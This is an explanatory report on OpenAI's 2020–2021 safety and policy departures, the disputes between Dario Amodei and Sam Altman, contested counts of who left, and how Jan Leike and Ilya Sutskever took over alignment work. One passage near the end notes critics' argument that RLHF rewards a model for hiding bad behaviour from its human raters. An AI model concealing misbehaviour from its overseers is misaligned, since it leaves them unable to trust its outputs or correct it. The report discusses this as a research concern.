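# How OpenAI rebuilt its safety and policy teams after the departures that founded Anthropic

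## What safety and policy teams did OpenAI have in 2020, and why did their leaders leave?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. Between December 2020 and early 2021, it lost Dario Amodei, its vice president of research; his sister Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy; Jack Clark, its policy director; Chris Olah, who led its interpretability work; and Paul Christiano, who led its alignment work. Most of those who left in those months founded or joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and now competes directly with OpenAI. The departures came shortly after OpenAI began selling access to its models, and it had to rebuild much of its safety and policy leadership.

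### OpenAI in 2020

The company was still small, with somewhat more than a hundred employees. Three years earlier it had about 60, according to Keach Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2026, which also ran in Mint as *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*. OpenAI's mission, set out in its Charter of April 2018, was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that critics of the company's later restructuring quote in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

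Research towards that aim cost more than OpenAI thought it could raise from donors, so in 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake (100 times for the earliest investors), and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In its announcement of the deal, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI said that building a product was the obvious way to cover costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

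OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It had 175 billion adjustable parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. In June, OpenAI opened an API, which let outside developers send text to GPT-3 over the internet and use its replies in their own software. In its year-end statement, OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product.

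### What the safety and policy teams worked on

OpenAI's main alignment group at the end of 2020 was the Reflection team, under Christiano. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. GPT-3 clearly showed the problem, because it was trained to continue internet text and was not rewarded for being helpful. It would often continue a question with more questions or a confident falsehood, since text like that is common on the internet.

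The best-known method in this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two outputs from a model. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any output, and the gap between two scores gives the odds that a person would prefer one output to the other. The original model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, and people had to judge less than one percent of what the agent did.

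RLHF is limited because its reward model learns what people approve of, and people approve of wrong answers when they can't spot the mistake. So alignment researchers also worked on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI work that people can't reliably check unaided.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, whereas alignment researchers using RLHF look only at its outputs. Olah's group spent much of 2020 studying image-recognition networks. They found individual neurons that respond to curves at a given angle or to dogs' heads, and traced how the networks combine simple detectors into more complex ones.

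Clark, a former technology journalist, ran OpenAI's policy research, which meant studying AI's risks, social effects and governance rather than lobbying. The research informed decisions about releasing models, such as the one in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, for nine months while OpenAI looked for signs of misuse.

| Position in 2020 | Holder | Field |
|---|---|---|
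| Vice president of research | Dario Amodei | Direction of research, jointly with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever |
| Vice president of safety and policy | Daniela Amodei | Safety and policy work |
| Head of the Reflection team | Paul Christiano | Alignment, including RLHF and scalable oversight |
| Head of interpretability | Chris Olah | The internal workings of neural networks |
| Policy director | Jack Clark | Policy research |

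Going by her title, Daniela Amodei oversaw Clark's staff. Christiano and Olah ran research teams, so they plausibly answered to her for safety and to her brother for research, but OpenAI's year-end statement does not make this clear. She had not come up as a safety researcher. Hagey describes her as a jill-of-all-trades who had worked on recruiting and engineering management and had co-led the language-model project with Alec Radford, the researcher behind the first GPT.

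### Safety researchers built GPT-3

In 2020, the people at OpenAI working on safety and those working on "capabilities", the field's word for making models more powerful, overlapped too much to be split into two departments. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao lists RLHF, code generation and scaling laws among the work that began as AI safety projects and later made OpenAI commercially successful.

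Elsewhere in the book, Hao traces the steps that led to GPT-3. One of Amodei's teams first tried RLHF on a toy problem, teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to move on to language, since people can discuss their values only with a model that handles language well, but Radford's first GPT was too weak for that. So Amodei and other safety researchers joined Radford and trained larger and larger models, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Another of Amodei's teams worked out scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. These laws suggested that a much bigger model would be much better. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand graphics processors, at a time when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at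 once for GPT-3. Some colleagues argued for growing in smaller steps, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed Amodei, and he won. Soon afterwards he became vice president of research.

Amodei argued for this on safety grounds. If OpenAI scaled as fast as possible and delayed releasing the result, it would have a lead over its rivals and could use that lead to make the model safe. The plan depended on OpenAI holding the model back and on rivals not rushing to catch up, and neither condition held for long. OpenAI opened the API within weeks of the GPT-3 paper, and Hao reports that the API increased interest in large language models at Google, DeepMind and Facebook, though the real rush came only after ChatGPT in late 2022.

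Because of this overlap, when OpenAI lost its safety leaders it also lost people who had built its most valuable model. The overlap also complicates the question of why they left, since Amodei's objection in 2020 can't have been to building powerful language models as such.

### The public explanations

OpenAI announced Amodei's exit on 29 December 2020, in a statement that also gave Mira Murati a wider role over research, product and partnerships. OpenAI wrote that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which they had told the company would probably involve less product development and more research. Altman wished them well and said he looked forward to years of collaboration. In remarks to staff earlier that month, Amodei had thanked Altman and said that they shared the goal of safe AGI.

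That statement is reliable on the date, the titles and Amodei's part in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it explains little about why people left. Both sides had reason to be polite, and OpenAI was careful to attribute the preference for research over product to the people leaving. The departures were less friendly if Kevin Roose's account in *The Atlantic* of September 2026, for which he interviewed more than 150 people, is right. According to a summary of that account by the Chinese journalist Long Yue (龙玥), *一场改变AI格局的决裂* (2026), Clark typed that he loved everyone during the last minutes of an all-staff video call in December 2020, and OpenAI then cut the people leaving off from the call, their email and Slack, and locked their laptops remotely.

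Amodei's own public explanation has changed in emphasis. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he said that arguing with someone else's vision is hopelessly unproductive, and that people should instead take those they trust and pursue their own. Exame's *Os dissidentes do ChatGPT* also reports that he answered "False" to the story that the group had rebelled against the Microsoft partnership. In the same interview, he denied that he had left because he disliked commercialisation, and pointed out that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. By June 2026 he was franker about the people involved, asking Bloomberg's Emily Chang why you would argue with someone whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust. Mint's *Why argue with someone you don't trust?* takes this as aimed at Altman, though Amodei did not name him.

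Hao, who calls the 2020–2021 departures "The Divorce", ties the two motives together. In *Gods and Demons* she traces the split to a disagreement about danger. Amodei and his co-founders took the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation more seriously than Altman and the other executives did. Many in OpenAI's safety group belonged early on to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and ranks runaway AI among the gravest threats. To someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, a chief executive who tells each person what that person wants to hear is dangerous, because his evasions might contribute to that outcome. Hao does not side with Anthropic, which she describes as trading on the contrast with OpenAI. She thinks the rival camps shared most of their assumptions, above all that AGI was coming and that they should be the ones to control it.

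### Microsoft and the merge-and-assist clause

The most specific charge against Altman concerns one promise in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI feared a late race to AGI in which nobody had time for precautions, so it promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. Caput reproduces the wording in *Their principles*. Insiders called this the merge-and-assist clause. Amodei had a personal stake in it because, according to TIME, he wrote most of the Charter.

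What happened to the clause in 2019 became public on 6 April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether people who had worked with Altman trusted him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) covered it the same day. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and, Tech Brew reported, obtained over 200 pages of notes that Amodei kept while at OpenAI.

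According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with the clause at the top, while OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft. Altman agreed to that top demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually got another colleague to confirm it directly to Altman. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei told the reporters. Altman says he does not remember this.

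The veto mattered because it let Microsoft block a merger or sale, the likeliest way for OpenAI to hand its staff, models and computers to a safer competitor. That made OpenAI's promise to stop competing and to assist much weaker. Still, Amodei's figure of eighty per cent seems inflated by anger, since OpenAI could have stopped training large models, or shared its research, without merging with anyone.

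Two reporters have read Amodei's notes, but the notes are one party's record of a quarrel. Altman has said he can't recall the confrontation, but his reply doesn't address whether Microsoft had the veto. In Roose's version, as Long summarizes it, Amodei also insists that Microsoft must have no power to block a future acquisition of OpenAI, but Altman tells him that Microsoft won't accept the term. Passing on a partner's refusal is quite different from agreeing to a demand and then denying what is in the contract. Both conversations may have taken place, at different stages. There is good evidence of a dispute over the veto, but without the contract drafts or on-the-record testimony from a third person, the claim that Altman lied remains an allegation.

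None of this contradicts Amodei's 2024 statement that it was "false" that he left because of the Microsoft deal. His complaint in the notes is about a term of the deal and how Altman handled it, and Microsoft's supercomputer was very useful to him.

A second dispute from the same period involved Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband and an OpenAI board member, who objected that the change to a capped-profit company undervalued the nonprofit. Farrow and Marantz cite notes from the time that record him voting against the change. The minutes record that he abstained, and OpenAI told the reporters that several employees remember him abstaining.

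### Older quarrels over trust, credit and power

The veto in 2019 was only part of the reason Amodei left, since he stayed another eighteen months and built GPT-3. Hagey, who spoke to current and former employees of both companies and to people close to their leaders, found much older grievances, many of which had little to do with safety.

In Hagey's account, the tension began in early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, at a group house in San Francisco where he lived with Daniela and Karnofsky. Brockman, a frequent visitor, argued that the makers of AI had to tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to publicize the boldest expectations, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman later saw that argument as showing a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

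Amodei joined OpenAI by the middle of that year. In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, had Brockman and Sutskever list every employee's contributions. Between 10 and 20 percent of the staff lost their jobs, which Amodei thought was needlessly cruel. That autumn an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired gave a talk on how OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, coordinate. The talk gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments, namely the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

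Everyone agrees that the "countries plan" came up in some form, but they disagree on how seriously OpenAI's leaders took it. Hagey writes that it circulated only briefly. Clark told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman's goal was to create a prisoner's dilemma in which no country could safely refuse to pay. According to several participants and documents from the time, the executives grew more excited about the plan until employees talked of quitting. Brockman maintains that he was not serious. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic*, as Long reports, that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country. That denial is hard to reconcile with an email Amodei sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017. In the email, which Roose quotes, Amodei warned that the plan would worsen an arms race and might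 lead to human rights atrocities. The email is better evidence than a memory nine years later. It proves that Amodei believed the plan was real but falls slightly short of proving that it was.

When Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised they would not be. Amodei then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could remove Altman himself if they thought he was doing badly. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed this to *The New Yorker*, though Brockman called the promise informal and Altman disputed the reporters' description of it as a deal for the title of chief executive. The promise to Amodei, which conflicted with this one, depends on Hagey's reporting.

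Brockman then wanted to work on the language models, but Dario Amodei did not want him involved. Altman lobbied for Brockman, while Daniela Amodei offered to step down as co-lead rather than accept him. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei gave his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. Brockman stayed off the project. Dario Amodei also felt that Altman played down his role, and he was annoyed when Brockman went on a podcast to talk about the Charter, to which Amodei had contributed more. These disputes fit awkwardly with an account of the departures based only on safety, because they show that the Amodeis could fight for territory as hard as anyone at OpenAI.

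By 2020 Amodei and Altman no longer trusted each other. During the closed testing of GPT-3, in Roose's account, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers, received one, and later claimed to have found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned. In his notes Amodei described a meeting at which Altman told him and Daniela that he knew on "good authority", from a senior executive, that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said it. Altman then denied having made the claim, according to a person briefed on the exchange. Altman remembers accusing the two only of "political behavior". Amodei concluded in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

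Sutskever, who was never close to Amodei, independently came to a similar view. He collected about seventy pages of Slack messages for the board before it briefly fired Altman in November 2023. His agreement supports the general charge that Altman misled colleagues, but it is not evidence about the particular conversations of 2019 and 2020.

A few of these people testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with accusations from former associates, including Amodei, and asked whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so, then changed his answer to a plain yes, Parameter reports. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that he had called Musk's hurry to reach AGI reckless at a staff meeting, and that Musk had called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy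 with a golden jackass and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to The American Bazaar (2026). This is minor evidence, but it comes from someone outside Anthropic and makes it harder to claim that Amodei became concerned about safety only after he had a rival company to promote. The jury found for Altman's side, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but it ruled on Musk's claims, not Amodei's.

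Altman told *The New Yorker* that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* interprets this remark as his account of why so many safety researchers have left. Altman also defended changing his mind, saying that the field changes very quickly. On a podcast in April 2026, he complained that the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI doesn't help. These comments all date from 2026 and concern a decade of friction, so they are only loosely relevant to what happened in 2020, but they fit Hao's picture of two camps with different ideas of the danger.

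Distrust that built up over three years explains the timing of the departures better than any single dispute, as both Amodei's recent remarks and Hagey's reporting suggest. Amodei could hardly separate safety from trust, because his plan for safety depended on leaders keeping their promises about when to release a model and when to stop. But this is mostly his side of the story, drawn from his notes, his interviews and people who know him, and it would be rash to assume that everyone left for the same reasons. Christiano, who led the alignment team, left to start his own research organisation rather than join Anthropic as an employee.

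## Who left, who stayed, and why do the counts disagree?

Christiano has said this himself. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, he recalled that safety-minded colleagues had objected to various decisions that sped up AI progress. He wrote that this was related to many departures, "though not directly my own". He belongs near the top of any list of safety people who left OpenAI, but not on a list of people who left OpenAI for Anthropic. In August 2022 an OpenAI employee and his critics hardly disagreed about the facts of the 2020–2021 departures, but they gave opposite impressions, largely because they were listing different groups of people.

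### The people who left

OpenAI's announcement named only Dario Amodei, so outsiders worked out the other names themselves. In a LessWrong thread from those weeks, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, commenters noted that Clark and Olah had announced their exits on Twitter. They passed on four more names from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI research, and relied on LinkedIn profiles for another three. Howie Lempel, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later posted a fuller list that added people's roles and two more employees. He warned that he had almost no inside knowledge of OpenAI, that he had written his notes for private use, and that LinkedIn is often a poor guide to what someone contributed.

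| Name | Work at OpenAI | Left | Went to | Basis for the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | Anthropic | LinkedIn |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | December 2020 | Anthropic | His own announcement |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability | December 2020 | Anthropic | His own announcement |
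| Paul Christiano | Head of the Reflection team | About January 2021 | Alignment Research Center | His own announcement |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Winter 2020–2021 | Anthropic | Hearsay, from Gwern |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling laws | Winter 2020–2021 | Anthropic | Hearsay, from Gwern |
| Tom Henighan | Technical safety | Winter 2020–2021 | Anthropic | Hearsay, from Gwern |
| Ben Mann | Security and safety working groups | Winter 2020–2021 | Anthropic | Hearsay, from Gwern |
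| Nicholas Joseph | Unclear | January 2021 | Anthropic | LinkedIn |
| Amanda Askell | Policy research | February 2021 | Anthropic | LinkedIn |
| Danny Hernandez | Policy research | Undated | Anthropic | Lempel's list |
| Kamal Ndousse | Unclear | Undated | Anthropic | Lempel's list |
| Jacob Jackson | Unclear | Winter 2020–2021 | His own project, Same Energy | LessWrong comment |

The hearsay matters less now because Brown, McCandlish and Mann went on to co-found Anthropic, so only the month they left is still uncertain. Their roles at OpenAI are less certain, since Lempel took Mann's from LinkedIn and only thought that McCandlish had led the scaling-laws research. Jared Kaplan, who worked on scaling laws and also co-founded Anthropic, is missing from the table because he had only been a consultant to OpenAI.

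Twelve of these fourteen people went to Anthropic, but the proportion was probably lower among all departures. Lempel was tracking people relevant to safety and would probably not have noticed an engineer who left that winter for Google. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that some people who joined Anthropic had left OpenAI earlier, so they don't belong to the 2020–2021 departures. Years later, a commenter returned to the LessWrong thread and wrote that 90 percent of the people discussed there now worked for Anthropic. The figure at the end of 2024 was closer to eleven in thirteen. One of the eleven was Jan Leike, who had joined OpenAI to lead alignment after Christiano left and moved to Anthropic only in 2024.

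Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that began with theoretical work on alignment. Habryka recalled that other safety-minded staff went to Redwood Research, another alignment nonprofit, but he didn't name them. Lempel also counted the loss of Karnofsky, who gave up his board seat, probably in 2021. One commenter said Karnofsky had remarked in an informal discussion that his fiancée's move to Anthropic gave him a conflict of interest. That account is second-hand, but it is a more ordinary explanation than other commenters' theories about board politics.

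### The seven members of the Reflection team

At the time, outsiders judged the damage to OpenAI's alignment work by which senior people left. One commenter in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* thought worse of OpenAI's effect on AI risk after hearing of Olah's and Clark's departures, and was waiting to see what happened with Christiano and his team. Christiano then announced that he had left too, and someone wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI.

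In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton (2022) labelled as incorrect the claim that most people working on alignment at OpenAI had left for Anthropic. He put this correction among the statements he meant to be uncontroversial, separate from his personal opinions. His evidence was the Reflection team, which had seven members at the end of 2020. Four of them still worked at OpenAI in August 2022, and none worked at Anthropic.

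Hilton didn't name the seven, but he pointed readers to the author list of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the team's September 2020 paper on RLHF. Its nine authors were Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeffrey Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Radford and Amodei worked elsewhere in the company, which leaves seven, including Christiano, the team lead. The three who had left by August 2022 were most likely Christiano, Ziegler and Stiennon, which would make Wu, Ouyang, Lowe and Voss the four who stayed. Judging by his later publications, Ziegler went to Redwood.

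Hilton's figure dates from August 2022, so it also reflects resignations that came long after those of Anthropic's founders. A researcher who quit in late 2021 for unrelated reasons would lower the count as much as Christiano does. The team may therefore have been more intact in the spring of 2021 than four in seven suggests. Still, it lost three of its seven members, including its lead, in under two years, which does not suggest stability. Hilton also excluded interpretability from the count, in parentheses, and this helps his case because he wrote elsewhere in the post that most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped.

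### What the critics thought the count missed

Habryka replied that the count was, as far as he knew, "literally true" but would leave readers with the wrong impression. In his understanding, a substantial group of people worked at OpenAI because they cared about safety, though many of them worked in engineering or other roles outside alignment research. They disagreed with the leadership, mostly about safety. When Amodei left, he took a lot of engineering and research talent with him, including, Habryka had heard, two of OpenAI's top four engineers. Other safety-minded people left around the same time because they saw less hope of doing safety research there without Amodei.

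If that is right, the Reflection team was a bad place to look for departures, because its members already had jobs doing alignment research and a project under way. An engineer who built GPT-3 hoping that Amodei would steer how OpenAI used it had much more reason to follow him out. Habryka said he might be totally wrong, and his figure of two engineers in four is hearsay without names. Still, Brown's exit supports the general idea, since he led the engineering of GPT-3 and was never on the Reflection team.

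Lempel's argument was easier to check. He accepted both of Hilton's numbers, but thought the result could look different if senior people counted for more and if the count included those who had made OpenAI pay attention to safety from other positions. According to her LinkedIn profile, Daniela Amodei had overseen the safety and policy teams. Dario Amodei had led the AI safety team before his promotion, and Lempel guessed that he kept contributing to safety work afterwards. Olah led a group that Lempel considered among the most relevant to extreme risks. The policy team lost its director and at least two others. Lempel added that he didn't know why any of these people had left, and that he didn't mean to imply by listing them that they had complaints about OpenAI's attitude to safety.

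Dario Amodei and Henighan are awkward cases for Hilton's count. Amodei is on the author list that Hilton used to identify the team, and Habryka, while agreeing that nobody from the team had gone directly to Anthropic, added "except Dario himself". Going by the organisation chart, Hilton was right to leave a vice president out. But Amodei had run the safety team and put his name to its main paper of the year, so it is hard to say he wasn't working on alignment. Henighan had a technical safety job and went to Anthropic, and the count excludes him only because, as Lempel guessed, he was on a different team.

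Adam Scholl, another commenter, was harsher. He thought that basically nobody held most of the misconceptions Hilton had chosen to refute. He accepted that Hilton's response about alignment staff addressed a real argument, but called it technically true and quite misleading.

### The loss by different denominators

The departure figures are as of August 2022 and are based on the assumption that the three missing members of the Reflection team are the ones named above.

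| Group at the end of 2020 | Size | Had left OpenAI | Had gone to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection team | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All authors of the summarization paper | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Heads of the alignment and interpretability teams | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Those two heads, the policy director and the two vice presidents | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Whole company | Somewhat more than 100 | At least 16 | At least 12 |

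Four of the seven people on the alignment team stayed, but all five safety leaders left. Christiano is the only person in both groups, so the number who left one group doesn't show how many left the other.

Twelve people out of somewhat more than a hundred is about a tenth of the company. This figure is rough because the list of leavers is incomplete and nobody has published an exact headcount for that December. Hilton's own staff numbers describe August 2022, after a good deal of hiring, so they don't help. The percentage also doesn't show how senior the leavers were. A company can lose a tenth of its staff in an ordinary year, but it is much less common to lose the vice president of research, the lead engineer of GPT-3 and the head of nearly every safety-related group within a few months.

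The claim Hilton was denying comes true only if alignment staff is defined more broadly than the Reflection team, none of whose seven members had gone to Anthropic. Adding everyone on the roster with a known safety or policy position who did go there (the two Amodeis, Olah, Clark, Henighan, Hernandez and Askell) makes seven out of fourteen, exactly half. Adding Mann, for his place in the safety working group, makes eight out of fifteen, a bare majority. But this count is heavily tilted towards Anthropic, because outside the Reflection team it includes only people who left. Several members of Olah's old team stayed at OpenAI, and adding just two of them brings the share back under half. The count also treats policy researchers as alignment researchers, which few people in the field would do.

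Hilton's narrow denial is therefore correct under almost any reasonable definition, but it doesn't address his critics' concern. They wanted to know whether anyone with power at OpenAI would still argue for caution when the company decided how fast to scale and what to release. Even if four researchers can continue a project without their team lead, they can't replace two vice presidents in arguing over those decisions.

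### How far to trust Hilton's account

Hilton disclosed that Altman and Mira Murati, by then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft of his post, and that Leike and Lowe were among those who gave feedback. He said that he had chosen to write the post and that its views were his own.

The review makes the count more reliable. Lowe had been on the Reflection team and Leike now ran its successor, so they would very likely have caught a wrong number. But the review also makes the post's omissions less reliable as evidence, because an employee whose chief executive is reading his draft isn't well placed to explain why colleagues resigned, and Hilton said little about it. He did criticize the company, writing that most of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities and that it should focus more on alignment. Forced to choose, he guessed that he would rather see its capabilities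 work slow down than speed up, though he was very unsure.

After Habryka and Lempel replied, Hilton added a sentence to the post saying that the count alone was "not intended to provide a complete picture" of the departures, which were more complicated than he was able to explain there. He told his critics he was making the change without commenting on the specifics, so he neither confirmed nor corrected Lempel's list. He may not have known enough to explain further, or he may have been unable to discuss it as an employee.

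Hardly anyone who had left filled the gap, and a partial explanation came out in 2024. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post written after the journalist Kelsey Piper had exposed the practice, describes the agreements OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign since at least 2017. Signatories promised never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. OpenAI threatened to take back the vested shares of those who refused, or to block their sale, and for many people these shares were worth millions of dollars. The post estimates that over 500 people may have signed. It names Clark and Christiano among those who might be bound, but infers this from their having worked at OpenAI and offers no evidence that either signed. Karnofsky confirmed that he had not signed.

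Former employees qualified this in the comments. One who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, had owned no shares to lose. He thought that only people employed after 2019 had faced that threat, which would include everyone in the 2020–2021 departures. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to head research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed. She had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable criticism, and she thought that confidentiality rules and the informal power of AI companies did more to keep people quiet. Whether or not he had signed, Christiano commented under Hilton's post that OpenAI had accelerated AI progress and had not adequately considered the downsides. The agreements did not silence everyone, but because of them, the fact that no former employee disputed Hilton's version or Lempel's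 is only weak evidence that either is right. Lempel himself had warned that a lack of corrections to his list would not be strong evidence that it was accurate.

In a December 2023 review of his post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton said his main regret was bringing up Anthropic at all, because he had not been able to do the subject justice. He had wanted to say that OpenAI had kept its capacity for alignment research, and he thought he should have said so without the comparison. In March 2026 he replaced that review with a much sharper note, which said that many of the post's claims no longer held and that he had dropped many of its opinions. He warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders have "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". He still roughly endorsed a May 2024 retrospective's assessment of whether his claims had been accurate when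 he made them, though his views had since become somewhat more negative.

The count of four in seven still holds. It never depended much on OpenAI's honesty, because the author list is public and the two critics who knew most about the departures accepted the number. Hilton's new warning casts more doubt on the parts of his post that relied on his judgment of his bosses, such as his opinion that OpenAI's leaders cared about reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Two of those leaders had reviewed the draft containing that opinion.

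## Who took over safety and alignment, and how did the teams grow again?

Mira Murati, who reviewed that draft alongside Altman, owed much of her authority to the 2020–2021 departures. She had led the launch of the API, and OpenAI announced her promotion to senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in its statement of 29 December 2020. Her title didn't mention safety, but Altman said in the statement that making AI safer was a priority for the whole company and "a key part of Mira's new role". OpenAI also promised organisational changes to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Murati now oversaw the fields both Amodeis had worked in, as well as products and relations with partners such as Microsoft.

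Sutskever, who had directed research with Dario Amodei, stayed on as chief scientist and presumably directed it alone after Amodei left.

### The posts OpenAI filled and the ones it let go

OpenAI seems to have left Daniela Amodei's vice presidency unfilled. She had led safety and policy since May 2020, according to The Decoder, and left about seven months later. OpenAI named no successor in its December statement, and when it reshuffled its executives in May 2022, none of the four new titles included safety or policy.

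| Post in 2020 | Holder | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president of research | Dario Amodei | Murati, from inside, took over research together with product and partnerships |
| Vice president of safety and policy | Daniela Amodei | No announced successor; safety became part of Murati's job |
| Head of the Reflection team | Paul Christiano | Jan Leike, from DeepMind |
| Head of interpretability | Chris Olah | Most of the research stopped |
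| Policy director | Jack Clark | Policy research continued, with about 15 researchers by August 2022 |

Altman (2022) announced the reshuffle on 5 May in *OpenAI leadership team update*. Murati became chief technology officer. Brockman, who had held that title, became president and was training the company's flagship models. Brad Lightcap, who already ran finance, legal, people and operations, became chief operating officer, with a wider role in commercial strategy. Chris Clark (not Jack Clark, the former policy director) took charge of the nonprofit parent and strategic projects.

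When Altman publicly announced Murati's promotion, he praised her for bringing research, product and partnerships together for the release of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. He did not mention safety, which had been a key part of her job seventeen months earlier. The notice was short and promotional, so the omission is weak evidence about how she spent her time.

### Leike takes over the Reflection team

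After Christiano's exit became public in January 2021, a commenter on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* reported that Jan Leike had recently joined OpenAI and would lead its alignment team.

Leike wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, then worked briefly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extreme risks. He spent the next four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, working on RLHF and recursive reward modelling (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He prototyped RLHF there, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He was the second author of the June 2017 paper on the method, so he had already worked with Christiano and Dario Amodei while at DeepMind.

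Recursive reward modelling is a form of scalable oversight in which researchers train AI assistants to help people judge another model's work. Suppose a model writes a program too long for anyone to check. People first use ordinary RLHF to train a second model to point out bugs. They can supervise this task unaided because checking one suspected bug takes much less effort than finding every bug. They then judge the program with the bug-finder's help, and their judgments train the model that writes programs. If the bug-finder's work also becomes too hard to judge, they train another assistant to help judge it, which is why the method is called recursive. Leike used the bug-finding example to explain scalable oversight in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. The method depends on work being easier to judge than to do at every level, and on small errors not accumulating from one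 assistant to the next.

Leike suited the team he inherited very well. It had just trained models to summarise text with RLHF, and iterated amplification, Christiano's own proposal for harder tasks, also had a person answer a difficult question with help from models that handled easier parts of it. Leike could therefore keep the remaining people and the direction of their work. Christiano seemed content with the result. A few months after leaving, he said that his old team still existed under Leike, that OpenAI had some other similar efforts, and that it still looked like a good place to do that sort of research.

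The drawback was that Leike, like the previous head of OpenAI's human-feedback work, was a human-feedback researcher and shared the team's assumptions. Several commenters under *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* argued that RLHF rewards a model for hiding bad behaviour from the people who rate it. A successor with a different approach to alignment might have pressed that objection within OpenAI. Interpretability work, which might have offered an independent check, also mostly stopped.

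Christiano returned in September 2026 as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

### Sutskever turns to safety

Leike led a research team and was not among the four executives in the May 2022 reshuffle. By that summer, Sutskever, the chief scientist, was the most senior person known to spend a large share of his time on safety. Jacob Hilton wrote in August 2022 that Sutskever had "recently pivoted to spending 50% of his time on safety".

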